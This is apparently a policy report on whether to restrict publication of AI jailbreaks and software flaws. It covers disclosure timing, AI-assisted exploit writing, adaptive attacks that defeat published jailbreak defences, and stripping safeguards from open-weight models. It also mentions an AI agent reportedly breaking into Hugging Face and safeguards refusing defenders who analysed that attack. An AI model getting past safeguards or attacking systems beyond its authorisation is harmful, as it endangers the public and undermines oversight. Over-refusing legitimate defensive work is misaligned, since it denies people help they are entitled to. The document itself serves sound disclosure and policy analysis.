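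Attackers could use AI to turn a published patch into a working attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview wrote working browser attacks within hours by studying public fixes, and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 developed attacks on six releases of Firefox from public information alone. A ban on exploit code would do little against someone who can produce the code from the patch. It would also be awkward to enforce, because some supposed exploits contain no exploit code. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that this is the most common reason his company rejects supposed exploits on the code-sharing site GitHub.

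### Whether publication speeds repair

The best-known evidence that publication speeds repair comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Ashish Arora and colleagues. The study compared how soon software makers patched public flaws and flaws that were still private. At any given moment, a maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was public. The flaws date from the early 2000s, and makers now have better systems for handling reports, so the effect may be smaller today.

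Deadlines also seem to affect how quickly makers fix flaws. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to makers, allows 120 days before it publishes. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. This is consistent with makers working towards the deadline, but the sample has no comparison group of makers without one. In the latest six weeks the median was 148 days, but this covers only 28 repairs.

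Many reported flaws go unrepaired. Google's Project Zero normally publishes the flaws it reports after 90 days, and by early 2022 makers had fixed 93 per cent of those it had reported between 2019 and 2021. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed only 5 per cent of the 3,216 flaws that Anthropic had sent them directly, though many of those reports were recent and many went to open-source projects that depend on a few volunteers. Publishing them all would put pressure on people who already have more reports than they can read. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) argues that checking reports and shipping repairs are now harder than finding flaws.

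Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, makes the same complaint in his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). He estimates that each report takes hours or days to assess, although the fix is usually quick once he has confirmed the flaw. AI can also write the fix, but not always well. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) reports that two leading models, when asked to patch six complex flaws, seldom closed every route to an attack without breaking something else. OpenAI reports much better results from a repair system it runs with partners, in which only 0.53 per cent of fixes had to be withdrawn. Both results may be right, because the six flaws were deliberately hard.

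Users then have to install the patch. One study that Lbath and colleagues cite found that a patch for ordinary desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90 per cent of machines in large organisations. Even if publication produces a patch quickly, attackers may still have plenty of targets.

### How often someone else finds a secret flaw

Two studies from 2017 gave very different estimates of rediscovery. The RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, used data on more than 200 exploits from a private collection and estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the underlying flaws each year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, published at Harvard, examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android phones and the encryption library OpenSSL. It concluded that between 15 and 20 per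 cent had at least two independent finders within a year.

The studies counted different things. The flaws RAND studied belonged to people who wanted to keep using them and so had every reason to collect ones that others would struggle to find. RAND could not tell if a foreign intelligence service had found the same flaw and kept quiet. The Harvard study counted duplicate reports to makers, so its sample came from popular products that many people were searching at once, often for a reward.

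What matters for a ban is how often attackers find secret flaws, and neither rate measures exactly that. RAND's figure is probably too low, because attackers seldom announce the flaws they have. The Harvard figure could be too high or too low, because the second finders it counted had reported their flaws, which attackers would not have done.

### Rediscovery with AI

By spring 2026, maintainers of important free software were receiving duplicate reports of security flaws far more often. Greg KH (2026) wrote in the email discussion "Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age" that separate groups were reporting the same Linux kernel flaws within the few days it took to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing program Samba, estimated that Samba received more than one report for "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, cited similar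 views from maintainers of software that directs internet traffic.

In response, the kernel's maintainers now ask people to treat any flaw they find with AI as already public. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes their new guidance that such flaws surface among several researchers at once, "often on the same day".

The security company Echo ran an experiment that seems to contradict them. It had three leading models search three open-source projects with the same software and checks. IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the models produced 121 distinct potential issues after filtering. Of these, one was found by all three models, 20 by two, and 100 by only one. On this evidence, someone using one model could easily miss a flaw that another finds. Echo sells a service that runs several models, so the result suits its business.

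Some of that disagreement is probably chance. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten cheaper models could find 95 flaws that the researchers' company's AI had already found. The best model found 65 in four attempts. On average, a single attempt found only 68 per cent of the flaws that the same model found in four, so even two runs of one model would have produced different results. But the test made rediscovery much easier than in practice, because the models were told which few files to examine. When given some background on the code, every model found the same 21 flaws, and no model found another 11.

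The number of people searching may explain the rest. If one person running one model has a 2 per cent chance of finding a certain flaw, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent searchers finds it is about 87 per cent. Echo measured the overlap between three searches, whereas Linux maintainers receive the results of many more.

Embargoes are also failing in practice. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, within six weeks. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attempts to exploit it began four days before the patches came out, and that mass attacks followed soon after them. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the details leaked one day before their planned disclosure. Somebody was therefore probably trying the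 flaw before the leak.

A public fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. Hyunwoo Kim reported a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag, and the maintainers agreed to keep its importance quiet until 12 May 2026. But Linux developers work in the open, so outsiders could see the fix. As jefftk (2026) explains in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, one of them noticed the change, understood what it meant and said so publicly. Kim then released the details before the full set of patches was ready. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reports that the breach of this agreement, on 7 May, was accidental.

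Bagnall draws a more cautious lesson from the same developments. If AI makes it easy to turn a patch into an attack, it becomes more important for everyone to patch at the same time, which requires some secrecy beforehand. This supports short embargoes but not permanent ones.

### A worked example

A simple model with assumed figures illustrates how these rates interact. Suppose Ines finds a flaw in Corvid's software that no attacker yet knows. If she keeps it secret, Corvid repairs it at a rate of s per year, and an attacker rediscovers it at a rate of r per year. If she publishes, attackers start using it at once, and Corvid repairs it at a rate of p per year. Assume that the rates are constant, so a rate of 2 per year means an average wait of six months, and that the flaw does equal harm each day it is exploited.

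If Ines publishes, the average exploited time is 1/p. If she stays silent, there is no exploited time unless an attacker finds the flaw before Corvid repairs it. The chance of that is r/(r + s), and the attacker then has an average of 1/s years to use the flaw. The average exploited time under secrecy is therefore:

r / [s(r + s)]

Publication does better when 1/p is smaller than this, which means when:

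p > s(1 + s/r)

Let Corvid take a year on average to repair a secret flaw, so that s = 1.

| | Slow rediscovery (r = 0.2) | Fast rediscovery (r = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attacker finds the flaw before repair | 1 in 6 | 4 in 5 |
| Average exploited time if Ines stays silent | 2 months | 9.6 months |
| Average repair time that publication must beat | 2 months | 9.6 months |
| The same, if publication makes each day ten times as harmful | 6 days | 29 days |

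At the slow rate, which is close to the Harvard estimate, publication must cut the average repair time from a year to under two months. At the fast rate, where an attacker finds the flaw after three months on average, a modest cut in repair time is enough.

If publication does not speed repair at all, secrecy is always better on this measure, because publication gives attackers the whole period until repair, while secrecy gives them on average only a fraction r/(r + s) of it. People who defend publishing a flaw that its maker cannot or will not fix need a reason that the model leaves out, such as letting customers stop using the product.

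The last row of the table shows what happens when publication attracts more attackers. If each exploited day does k times as much harm, p must be k times as high. Bilge and Dumitraş found that attacks increased by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, so this could easily decide whether publication does more harm than good.

Arora's result implies, as a rough estimate, that if publication makes repair two and a half times as fast, it is better than secrecy only when r, the rate at which attackers find a flaw independently, is more than two-thirds of s, the rate of repair without publication. That is before counting the extra attackers publication brings. Samba's duplicate discoveries suggest a ratio a little below two-thirds. If a third of flaws are found by a second person before repair, r is half of s, and publication would have to triple the speed of repair. Most of those second finders were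 presumably honest, so the rate for attackers could be lower still.

Coordinated disclosure can do better than either choice. Suppose Ines reports the flaw privately with a deadline, and Corvid responds by repairing it in an average of three months instead of a year. The average time the flaw is exploited before repair falls from two months to about four days with slow rediscovery, and from 9.6 months to six weeks with fast rediscovery. A ban that took away her leverage could lose this benefit even if nobody wanted to publish early.

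### Whether developers fix jailbreaks

The model requires a repair rate, but nobody has a good estimate of one for jailbreaks. Developers do not publish the dates of each report and fix, as the Zero Day Initiative does. The only evidence is a handful of cases, which support different conclusions.

*"Do Anything Now"* (Shen et al., 2024) covers 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. The five most effective succeeded about 95 per cent of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one of them had been online for more than 240 days. OpenAI could have found it, so publication alone had not produced a reliable repair. Safeguards were much simpler then, but FAR.AI more recently found that a public jailbreak of one DeepSeek model worked unchanged on the next, which suggests that some developers still leave known jailbreaks unfixed.

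Anthropic blocked the technique in the Amazon report within three weeks of the government's order. Nobody had published the technique, so the case shows how fast a developer can act under pressure from officials. SpaceXAI sent Barton-Cooper only an automated reply to his private report. The repair rate for unpublished jailbreaks therefore seems to depend heavily on the company. If a developer is responsive, publication speeds up the fix only slightly and temporarily exposes users. Publication may be the only way to get an unresponsive developer to fix a jailbreak, but it may also just give attackers the jailbreak without leading to a fix.

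A fix to a hosted model reaches every customer at once, so a quick repair after publication helps more than it would for a program on millions of separate machines.

It is harder to know whether the repair lasts. DeepSeek may never have fixed the jailbreak, or the weakness may have come back with new training, and FAR.AI's result does not show which. A developer could keep old jailbreaks and try them on every new model, as software makers do with old bugs, but outsiders can check this only if they also have the prompts.

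A jailbreak for one company's model sometimes works on another's too. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues built attacks on freely available models and tried them on commercial ones. The attacks succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-4 but only 2 per cent against Claude 2. Nicholas Meade and colleagues tested 13 open models in 2024 and found that such attacks did not transfer consistently. So Ines can't tell in advance whether posting Corvid's jailbreak would endanger its rivals, or whether staying silent would leave them with the same flaw. She could find out by sending it to them privately.

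Nobody has good measurements of how often people rediscover jailbreaks. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. That is still very short compared with the time it takes to find software flaws, though these experts were skilled and later models may be harder to jailbreak. An attacker doesn't need to find Ines's jailbreak, since a different one that unblocks the same tasks will do. If many such substitutes exist, keeping hers secret gives little protection, and so does repairing it unless Corvid blocks the whole class.

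### Defences that looked strong

Open testing also shows which defences fail, a benefit that exploited time does not measure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues from several AI companies and universities, re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and against hidden instructions in the text a model reads. The original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the 12 more than 90 per cent of the time. In a separate prize contest, more than 500 participants defeated every defence they faced.

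The original tests used fixed attacks, but real attackers can adapt theirs to the defence. A company that relied on those papers would have thought itself nearly safe. Many of the 12 defences were research prototypes, and a commercial model with several layers of protection may be harder to break. But outsiders could correct the original results only because the inventors had published how their defences worked and critics were free to publish the failures.

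Anthropic's experience shows that a wider group of testers can find what a smaller one missed. It first invited 183 people to attack an early version of its classifiers, and they found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,000 hours. In February 2025 it opened a newer version to the public for about a week, and 339 people took part. Four got through all eight levels of forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the early version refused far too many harmless requests and Anthropic had made the new one more permissive. Still, customers needed to know about weaknesses in the version that was practical to use, and the public testers found one in days.

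Anthropic could announce those results without releasing the winning prompts. *The Attacker Moves Second* gives more detail about its methods, so a ban that allowed only statements about severity would permit the announcement but could block much of the paper.

### Models that nobody can recall

The developer of an open-weight model releases the trained model itself, so anyone can download and run it. If someone finds a jailbreak, the developer can improve the next version but cannot repair or withdraw the copies people already have. The repair rate for those copies is zero, whatever Ines does. Keeping the jailbreak secret only delays exploitation until an attacker finds it, which takes an average of five years at the slow rate in the worked example and three months at the fast one.

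Keeping jailbreaks secret does little to prevent misuse of downloaded models, even though on that reasoning secrecy looks most attractive where repair is impossible. Someone who has downloaded a model seldom needs a jailbreak, because he can train the model to stop refusing. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues removed most of the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Hiding a jailbreak of such a model mainly protects the companies that offer the model as an online service, and they can add their own filters if somebody tells them what to block.

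Open-weight models also limit how long secrecy about a closed model is useful. Lbath and colleagues estimate that open-weight models reach the same scores on security tests about eight months after closed models. The gap can be shorter. GLM-5.3 came out four months after selected partners got access to Mythos Preview, and in Anthropic's tests it built complete attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, against 14 per cent for Mythos Preview. If Ines had found a jailbreak that released Mythos Preview's hacking skills, her silence would have kept those skills from most attackers for about four months. That is long enough to repair much software, if its maintainers can keep up. The figures cover only cyberattacks, so the delay for help with biological weapons could be different.

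## How legal risk changes research, and what protects AI red-teamers

Fixing flaws depends on people who look for them and are willing to report them. Some give up because they fear a lawsuit, a prosecution or the loss of an account. A law against publication would add to that fear, so it matters how much research people already abandon.

### What researchers told interviewers

*Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026) gives the fullest account. Park and Thomas interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain who had faced legal risk over their work, and eight professionals, including lawyers, who support such researchers. The researchers described 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. The interviews totalled 54 hours and ran from November 2024 to January 2026, according to *Above the Parapets*, a summary by disclose.io, which campaigns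 for legal protection of security research.

In *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), participants described abandoning projects, pulling conference talks and suppressing results, though others carried on despite the risk. Some had found flaws and told nobody, which Park and Thomas call stockpiling. Three said people had offered them life-changing sums for their stockpiles and their silence, and they did not always know who was asking. One admitted thinking hard about the money before refusing. A researcher who is afraid to report a flaw may therefore leave it unrepaired and available to buyers. If Ines were too afraid to contact Corvid, her jailbreak would keep working, and only she could decide what happened to it.

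Participants mentioned contract law far more often than any other legal risk, because ordinary research methods can breach a product's terms of service. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, came second, followed by the copyright law on digital locks, defamation, Britain's Computer Misuse Act and fraud. Researchers worry about defamation when a company insists a published finding is false. Fraud comes up when they open accounts under invented identities, for example to see which advertisements a platform shows to different people.

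In earlier interviews by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, researchers were more concerned about copyright. Nearly half of them called the copyright law a significant risk, Gizmodo reported, and few felt able to judge what it allowed. The exemption for security research has grown since its early days, which may be one reason contracts now worry people more.

Park and Thomas chose people who had faced legal risk, so their study cannot show what share of all researchers have given up a project or kept a flaw secret. Pisaniello and colleagues warn that the accounts cannot be compared quantitatively. In its summary, disclose.io nevertheless claims that stockpiling is happening "at scale", which 36 interviews cannot establish. It has some reason to favor the study, because Park and Thomas recommend disclose.io to companies that want help. The ranking of legal fears is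 similarly limited because it reflects how often each law came up in conversation, and a law that people rarely mentioned could still have stopped more work.

### Surveys of security researchers

Three surveys quantify these experiences. The oldest, *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* by the NTIA Awareness and Adoption Group, came out of talks that a US government agency convened between companies and researchers. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues published the second, *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, in 2017. The third, *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), covered both researchers and journalists.

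| Survey | Respondents | Fear and threats | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA Awareness and Adoption Group, 2016 | 414 researchers | 60% feared legal proceedings if they disclosed a flaw | 4% did not usually reveal the flaws they found |
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, 2017 | 110 researchers | 22% had received legal threats; just under 2% had been defendants in court | More than 38% had avoided a target because of legal concerns |
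| Doe and Whittaker, 2026 | 90 researchers and 22 journalists | About half had received legal threats | 44% said fear of threats, legal or criminal, had affected their work |

The rise from 22 per cent to about half does not show that threats have doubled. Doe and Whittaker recruited through newsletters and social media for a survey advertised as being about threats, which would attract people who had received one. Gamero-Garrido's team wrote to 1,369 people from security mailing lists and described its survey as being about the challenges of research in general. Only 8 per cent of them ended up in the sample, so that sample may be skewed too.

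Respondents to the 2017 survey were one and a half times as likely to agree strongly that legal concerns had put them off a target as to agree strongly about other obstacles, such as a lack of data or time. In written answers, one said he had destroyed his notes and another that he "sat on a vuln for a decade". A quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action nevertheless said that legal concerns had kept them away from a target. Some may have answered carelessly, while others may have had nothing to fear because they had avoided every company with a reputation for suing.

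Researchers can try to remove the legal risk by asking a company for permission before testing its product. In a study by Gamero-Garrido's team, two academics and two independent researchers with good track records asked 75 technology companies for this permission. Among the 53 companies whose reactions the team could count, the academics got permission from 13 of 33 and the independents from 2 of 20. Most companies never answered the independents. Of the 15 that agreed, four wanted editorial control over the published results and two wanted a non-disclosure agreement.

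### Whether the fear is exaggerated

Software companies have argued that researchers' fears are out of proportion. The Business Software Alliance, their trade group, told the Copyright Office that there was very little evidence of researchers turning down good-faith work because of the law. The surveys give this argument some support. Two of Gamero-Garrido's 110 respondents had ended up in court. In the 2016 survey, 92 per cent of respondents usually coordinated disclosure, and the NTIA group concluded that fear of legal action was "not a barrier per se", though it might change how people disclosed. Of Doe and Whittaker's respondents who received a legal threat, 63 per cent did not retract or change anything.

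Lawsuits are a poor measure of legal risk's effect on research, however, because a threat that works never reaches court. About 24 of the 110 respondents to the 2017 survey had received a threat, and half of them strongly agreed that legal concerns had made them avoid a target. Threats can do harm even if the company never acts on them. Participants told Pisaniello and colleagues that threats with a doubtful legal basis disrupted work and cost money. One participant who was threatened over graduate research was too frightened to eat and lost weight.

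Legal threats also seem to work better than threats from criminals. Doe and Whittaker found that 85 per cent of researchers changed nothing after a threat from a criminal, compared with 63 per cent after a legal threat. Many people did not believe the criminals would act, whereas an employer may well believe a law firm. Some respondents said their employer decided to retract because it did not want to fight or risk a lawsuit.

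Many legal threats are probably bluffs. One lawyer told Park and Thomas that companies often dropped their threats as soon as he or a colleague began representing the researcher. This supports the sceptics' view that the legal danger is smaller than it looks, but it does little to help researchers who cannot afford a lawyer. University lawyers don't always help, because they represent the university, and participants' experiences with them were more often bad than good.

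Most researchers persist and few go to court, as the sceptics say. Legal risk mostly reduces research earlier, when people decide what to study, and nobody has measured how many flaws stayed unrepaired as a result. The surveys could overstate the effect, because people with a grievance are more likely to answer, or understate it, because people who left the field over legal trouble are unlikely to be on a security mailing list.

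### Terms of service and account bans

Contracts matter even more in AI research, because researchers can't test a hosted model without opening an account and accepting the company's terms. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) showed that in early 2024 those terms prohibited much of the work that outside red-teamers did. A company's usage policy listed the answers users must not seek, such as hate speech or help with weapons. Its terms of service made any breach of that policy a breach of contract, and the company could respond by closing the account or suing.

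Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. It repeatedly suspended, without warning or refund, an artist who was showing that its model reproduced copyrighted pictures. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts.

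Suspending a researcher's account is quicker and cheaper for a company than suing her, and it can do her more practical harm if she needs the account for other projects. Longpre and colleagues thought suspensions encouraged researchers to study less sensitive problems, or to work on models they could download and run themselves. If so, companies could reduce outside scrutiny of their most widely used models without suing anyone.

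This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had chosen to do such research, so it leaves out anyone the terms had already deterred, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. They also concede that enforcement was often lax, and plenty of research went ahead. A collection of papers from the four main security conferences contains 359 on AI security and safety from 2020 to 2024. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) reply in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that much of the published work comes from laboratories with direct connections to the companies they test, and that thousands of less well-connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk. That is plausible, though they offer no count of people who stayed away. Pliny's decision to withhold a jailbreak is at least one case, but he feared a government order against the model more than a lawsuit against himself.

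### The safe-harbour proposals

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise good-faith researchers a legal safe harbour, which would protect them from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect their accounts.

Suppose Corvid made both promises. Ines could test its model for any behaviour its usage policy forbids, as long as she did not disrupt the service or look at other people's data. She would promptly report what she found and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. In return, Corvid would waive the terms of service that her research broke, treat her work as authorised under the hacking law, and make no claim under the copyright law. If its automatic systems closed her account, she could appeal through a transparent process, ideally with independent reviewers.

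Someone other than Corvid would have to judge whether she had acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic offered safe harbours for conventional security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A company with that power can withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings embarrass it.

One objection is that a criminal could pose as a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection depends on conduct, which a court or reviewer can check afterwards. Someone who extracts instructions for a weapon and never reports the flaw gets no protection. This answer works well for lawsuits but less well for account access, because the criminal already has the instructions by the time anyone reviews his conduct. They therefore suggest an alternative in which universities or non-profits vet researchers in advance, give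 them access through a traceable key and answer for any misuse. Vetting would be safer, but it could shut out people like Ines who have no institution behind them, much as companies ignored the independent researchers in 2017.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. OpenAI had already extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft. Several other companies told Klyman and colleagues that they would change nothing until the government made them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly proposes protection from lawsuits and suspensions, but not blanket immunity. It notes that developers could get close to this without legislation by publishing permission to test and promising not to retaliate.

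A safe harbour protects Ines but does not settle whom else she should warn. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and many of the same colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company programmes that accept more than conventional security bugs, and a shared centre to pass each report to every developer the flaw might affect. Little of this exists yet. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), efforts to catalogue AI flaws are fragmented. The AI Incident Database collects publicly reported harms, and the AI Vulnerability Database takes submissions from users. Both are public, so neither is suitable for reporting a universal jailbreak that still works.

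### What companies promise now

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), the broadest check of company policies, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36 per cent had no public way to report a flaw. Among companies that develop models, the figure was 8 per cent. Some form of safe harbour appeared in 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18 per cent of those that didn't.

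Those safe harbours may not help someone who finds a jailbreak, because a promise not to sue over research within a programme's scope does not cover research outside it. Only 11 companies mentioned jailbreaks, and three of those accepted jailbreak reports as eligible.

Piao and colleagues examined several reasons that companies gave for their policies on jailbreaks. Google said in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may not be feasible. OpenAI likewise said that some problems with its models could not be fixed directly. Google's point about sessions makes sense if a security programme exists to protect one customer from another. It is much less convincing for a jailbreak that helps a user build a weapon, because the people at risk are not customers in any session.

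Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI still excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes in the summer of 2026. Anthropic let people publish cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 after coordinating the timing, but both Anthropic and OpenAI required secrecy in their paid programmes for chemical and biological jailbreaks. For ordinary security flaws, OpenAI's policy in 2025 asked researchers to keep details confidential until the company authorised their release. It aimed to do so within 90 days, which is a useful target but leaves the decision with OpenAI.

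The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets a firmer limit. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models to look for severe risks after release. The companies also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which may not delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

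The code's example of such necessity is a finding whose publication would materially increase the risk. A working universal jailbreak could easily meet that description, so the deadline may be weakest for the findings that companies most want to suppress. The code is also voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. Companies set criteria for which evaluators get access, so the promise may not cover Ines, who only bought an account.

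### What American law protects

No company can promise that the government won't prosecute. The Justice Department came close to making that promise in 2022, when it told federal prosecutors to decline computer-crime cases over good-faith security research. In the talk described in *How Hackers Helped the DOJ Protect Security Researchers*, Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, recalls that the policy followed months of weekly calls about where legitimate research ends.

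The policy instructs prosecutors but does not change the law. The department states that the policy "may not be relied upon to create a right or benefit" enforceable in court, so a researcher who was charged anyway could not use it to have the case dismissed. A later attorney general could also withdraw it. It does not stop a company from suing under the hacking law. The policy covers the testing of a "security flaw or vulnerability", and a prosecutor might not think that phrase includes persuading a chatbot to say something offensive.

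The Supreme Court has given researchers more durable protection by reading the hacking law narrowly. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), it held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. Ines could make a similar argument, since Corvid sold her the right to send prompts to its model. But a prosecutor could reply that the safeguards marked off answers she was not entitled to reach. Bailey considers it unsettled whether a jailbreak prompt counts as unauthorised access to a computer that exists to take users' commands.

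*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) warns that *Van Buren* and the charging policy have led many people to believe most of the legal danger has passed. It finds that many academics do not consider legal risk, or assume their university's ethics board has dealt with it. The target's consent would remove most of the risk, which is another reason a company's published permission is valuable.

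Researchers can also face trade-secret and contract claims, which are separate from hacking and fraud law. In July 2026 a federal judge in Georgia ordered the security firm Paradigm Shift Technology and a researcher, Mario Del Gaudio, to take down an article and code about an iPhone flaw that cannot be patched. Del Gaudio had been a contractor for Magnet Forensics, which said the attack came from its own secret work. Paradigm Shift said its research was independent. The judge thought Magnet was likely to win on both claims, although the article had been public for five weeks. *Policy Pulse* points out that the usual safe harbours do not cover such claims. Even without a new law on publication, an AI company could try the same approach against a former contractor who published a jailbreak.

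Britain plans to add a very narrow defence to its computer-crime law. As reported in July 2026, it would protect only British nationals with a particular professional accreditation, about 300 of the country's 69,600 cybersecurity workers. They could scan internet-connected systems but would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw, without confirming it or assessing its severity. A researcher working under those limits could not tell a company whether a jailbreak worked reliably or what it unblocked.

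### Ten state bills

American states have concentrated on regulating developers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, an August 2026 review by disclose.io, covers ten bills on advanced AI from seven states. Four had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. The bills generally require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, publish their safety measures and report serious incidents. None creates an offence for researchers or a safe harbour for security research that uses an advanced model.

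The review finds that the bills may indirectly hinder testers. Most of the bills list cyberattacks among the risks a developer must plan for, so the developer has to adopt safeguards against them. Developers often cannot tell testers from criminals, so a legal duty to prevent attacks gives them one more reason to refuse both. The duty applies only to disasters, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage, but the safeguards apply to everyday requests. disclose.io calls this effect an inference because no bill orders a developer to filter prompts.

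Developers were already refusing such requests for their own reasons. In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the safeguards blocked them, and they had to use an open-weight Chinese model instead. This case shows that refusals can hinder defenders, but not that state laws have made the problem worse. Showing that would require comparing refusals before and after the laws took effect.

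Michigan's bill covers any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by" a model, whether or not the target's owner agreed to it. Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that damages data or a system, or makes them unavailable. If a hospital hires someone to attack its own network with an AI model's help, Connecticut's definition doesn't cover that work. disclose.io wants other states to copy this wording and add a sentence saying that developers need not refuse good-faith research on systems the user is authorised to test.

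Both changes would help the hospital's tester more than they would help Ines. She is testing Corvid's own model, so she would need Corvid's authorisation, and none of the ten bills would require Corvid to give it.

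## Three possible bans tested against the cases

Governments have restricted the publication of codes, inventions and software flaws in several ways since 1933, but few of their rules require repairs.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it restricts | Does purpose matter? | How long it lasts | Must anyone repair the flaw? | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 Act | Current and former government insiders | Diplomatic codes and messages | No | No end date | No | Criminal courts |
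| Section 798 | Anyone | Classified facts about codes and communications intelligence | No | While classified | No | Criminal courts, but perhaps not the classification |
| Patent secrecy orders | Patent applicants | The invention | No | Usually a year, renewable | No | Commerce Secretary, on appeal |
| NSA requests of 2026 | Three AI companies, reportedly | Cryptographic research | No | Unknown | No, though the NSA urged an upgrade | Nobody, as far as outsiders know |
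| Copyright law on digital locks | Anyone | Breaking locks and supplying tools | Mainly in criminal cases | No end date, but exemptions last three years | No | Courts, and the Librarian of Congress for exemptions |
| Intrusion-software controls | Exporters | Spyware tools and know-how | Yes, since reports meant to get a flaw fixed are exempt | No end date | No | Licensing officials |
| China's 2021 rules | Anyone who publishes flaws | Unrepaired flaws and attack tools | No | Until the maker acts | Yes, the maker | Ministries |

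China's rules do require repair, but like the other restrictions on publication, they set no date after which a researcher may publish if the maker does nothing.

American legislators do not appear to have proposed a ban on publishing jailbreaks, though an obscure state bill could easily have gone unnoticed. The prominent AI bills regulate companies. For example, POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI firms to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous. The three drafts below are therefore hypothetical.

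### The drafts

The insider rule copies the 1933 Act, which protected named material, ignored motive and covered people who had left their jobs:

> People who work or have worked for an AI developer, or have tested its models under contract, may not publish the prompts for an unrepaired jailbreak or the settings of a safeguard if they learned of them through that work. They may say that a flaw exists and how severe it is.

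The harm-based ban is a general ban, but it covers only ready-to-use material:

> Nobody may publish or sell a working jailbreak if they intend it to help someone cause death, serious injury or the failure of an essential service, or know it probably will. A jailbreak counts as working if a stranger could use it without further research.

The timed embargo delays publication and gives the developer duties in return:

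> Anyone who wants to publish or sell details of how a universal jailbreak works must first report it to the developer and to a public testing body, then wait until the developer has known of it for 90 days. The developer must reply within 7 days, and within 30 days must tell the testing body how it will repair the flaw. After 90 days, anyone who has reported the jailbreak may publish it, and no contract may prevent them. During the wait, people may share it in confidence to check or repair it.

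The last sentence lets a researcher ask a colleague to check her work, which China's rules forbid if the colleague is abroad. Only people who want to publish or sell a jailbreak have to report it. If everyone who found one had to report it, ordinary users who stumbled on one and forgot about it would be breaking the law. So would Pliny, who said he was keeping his jailbreak to himself.

### Four people

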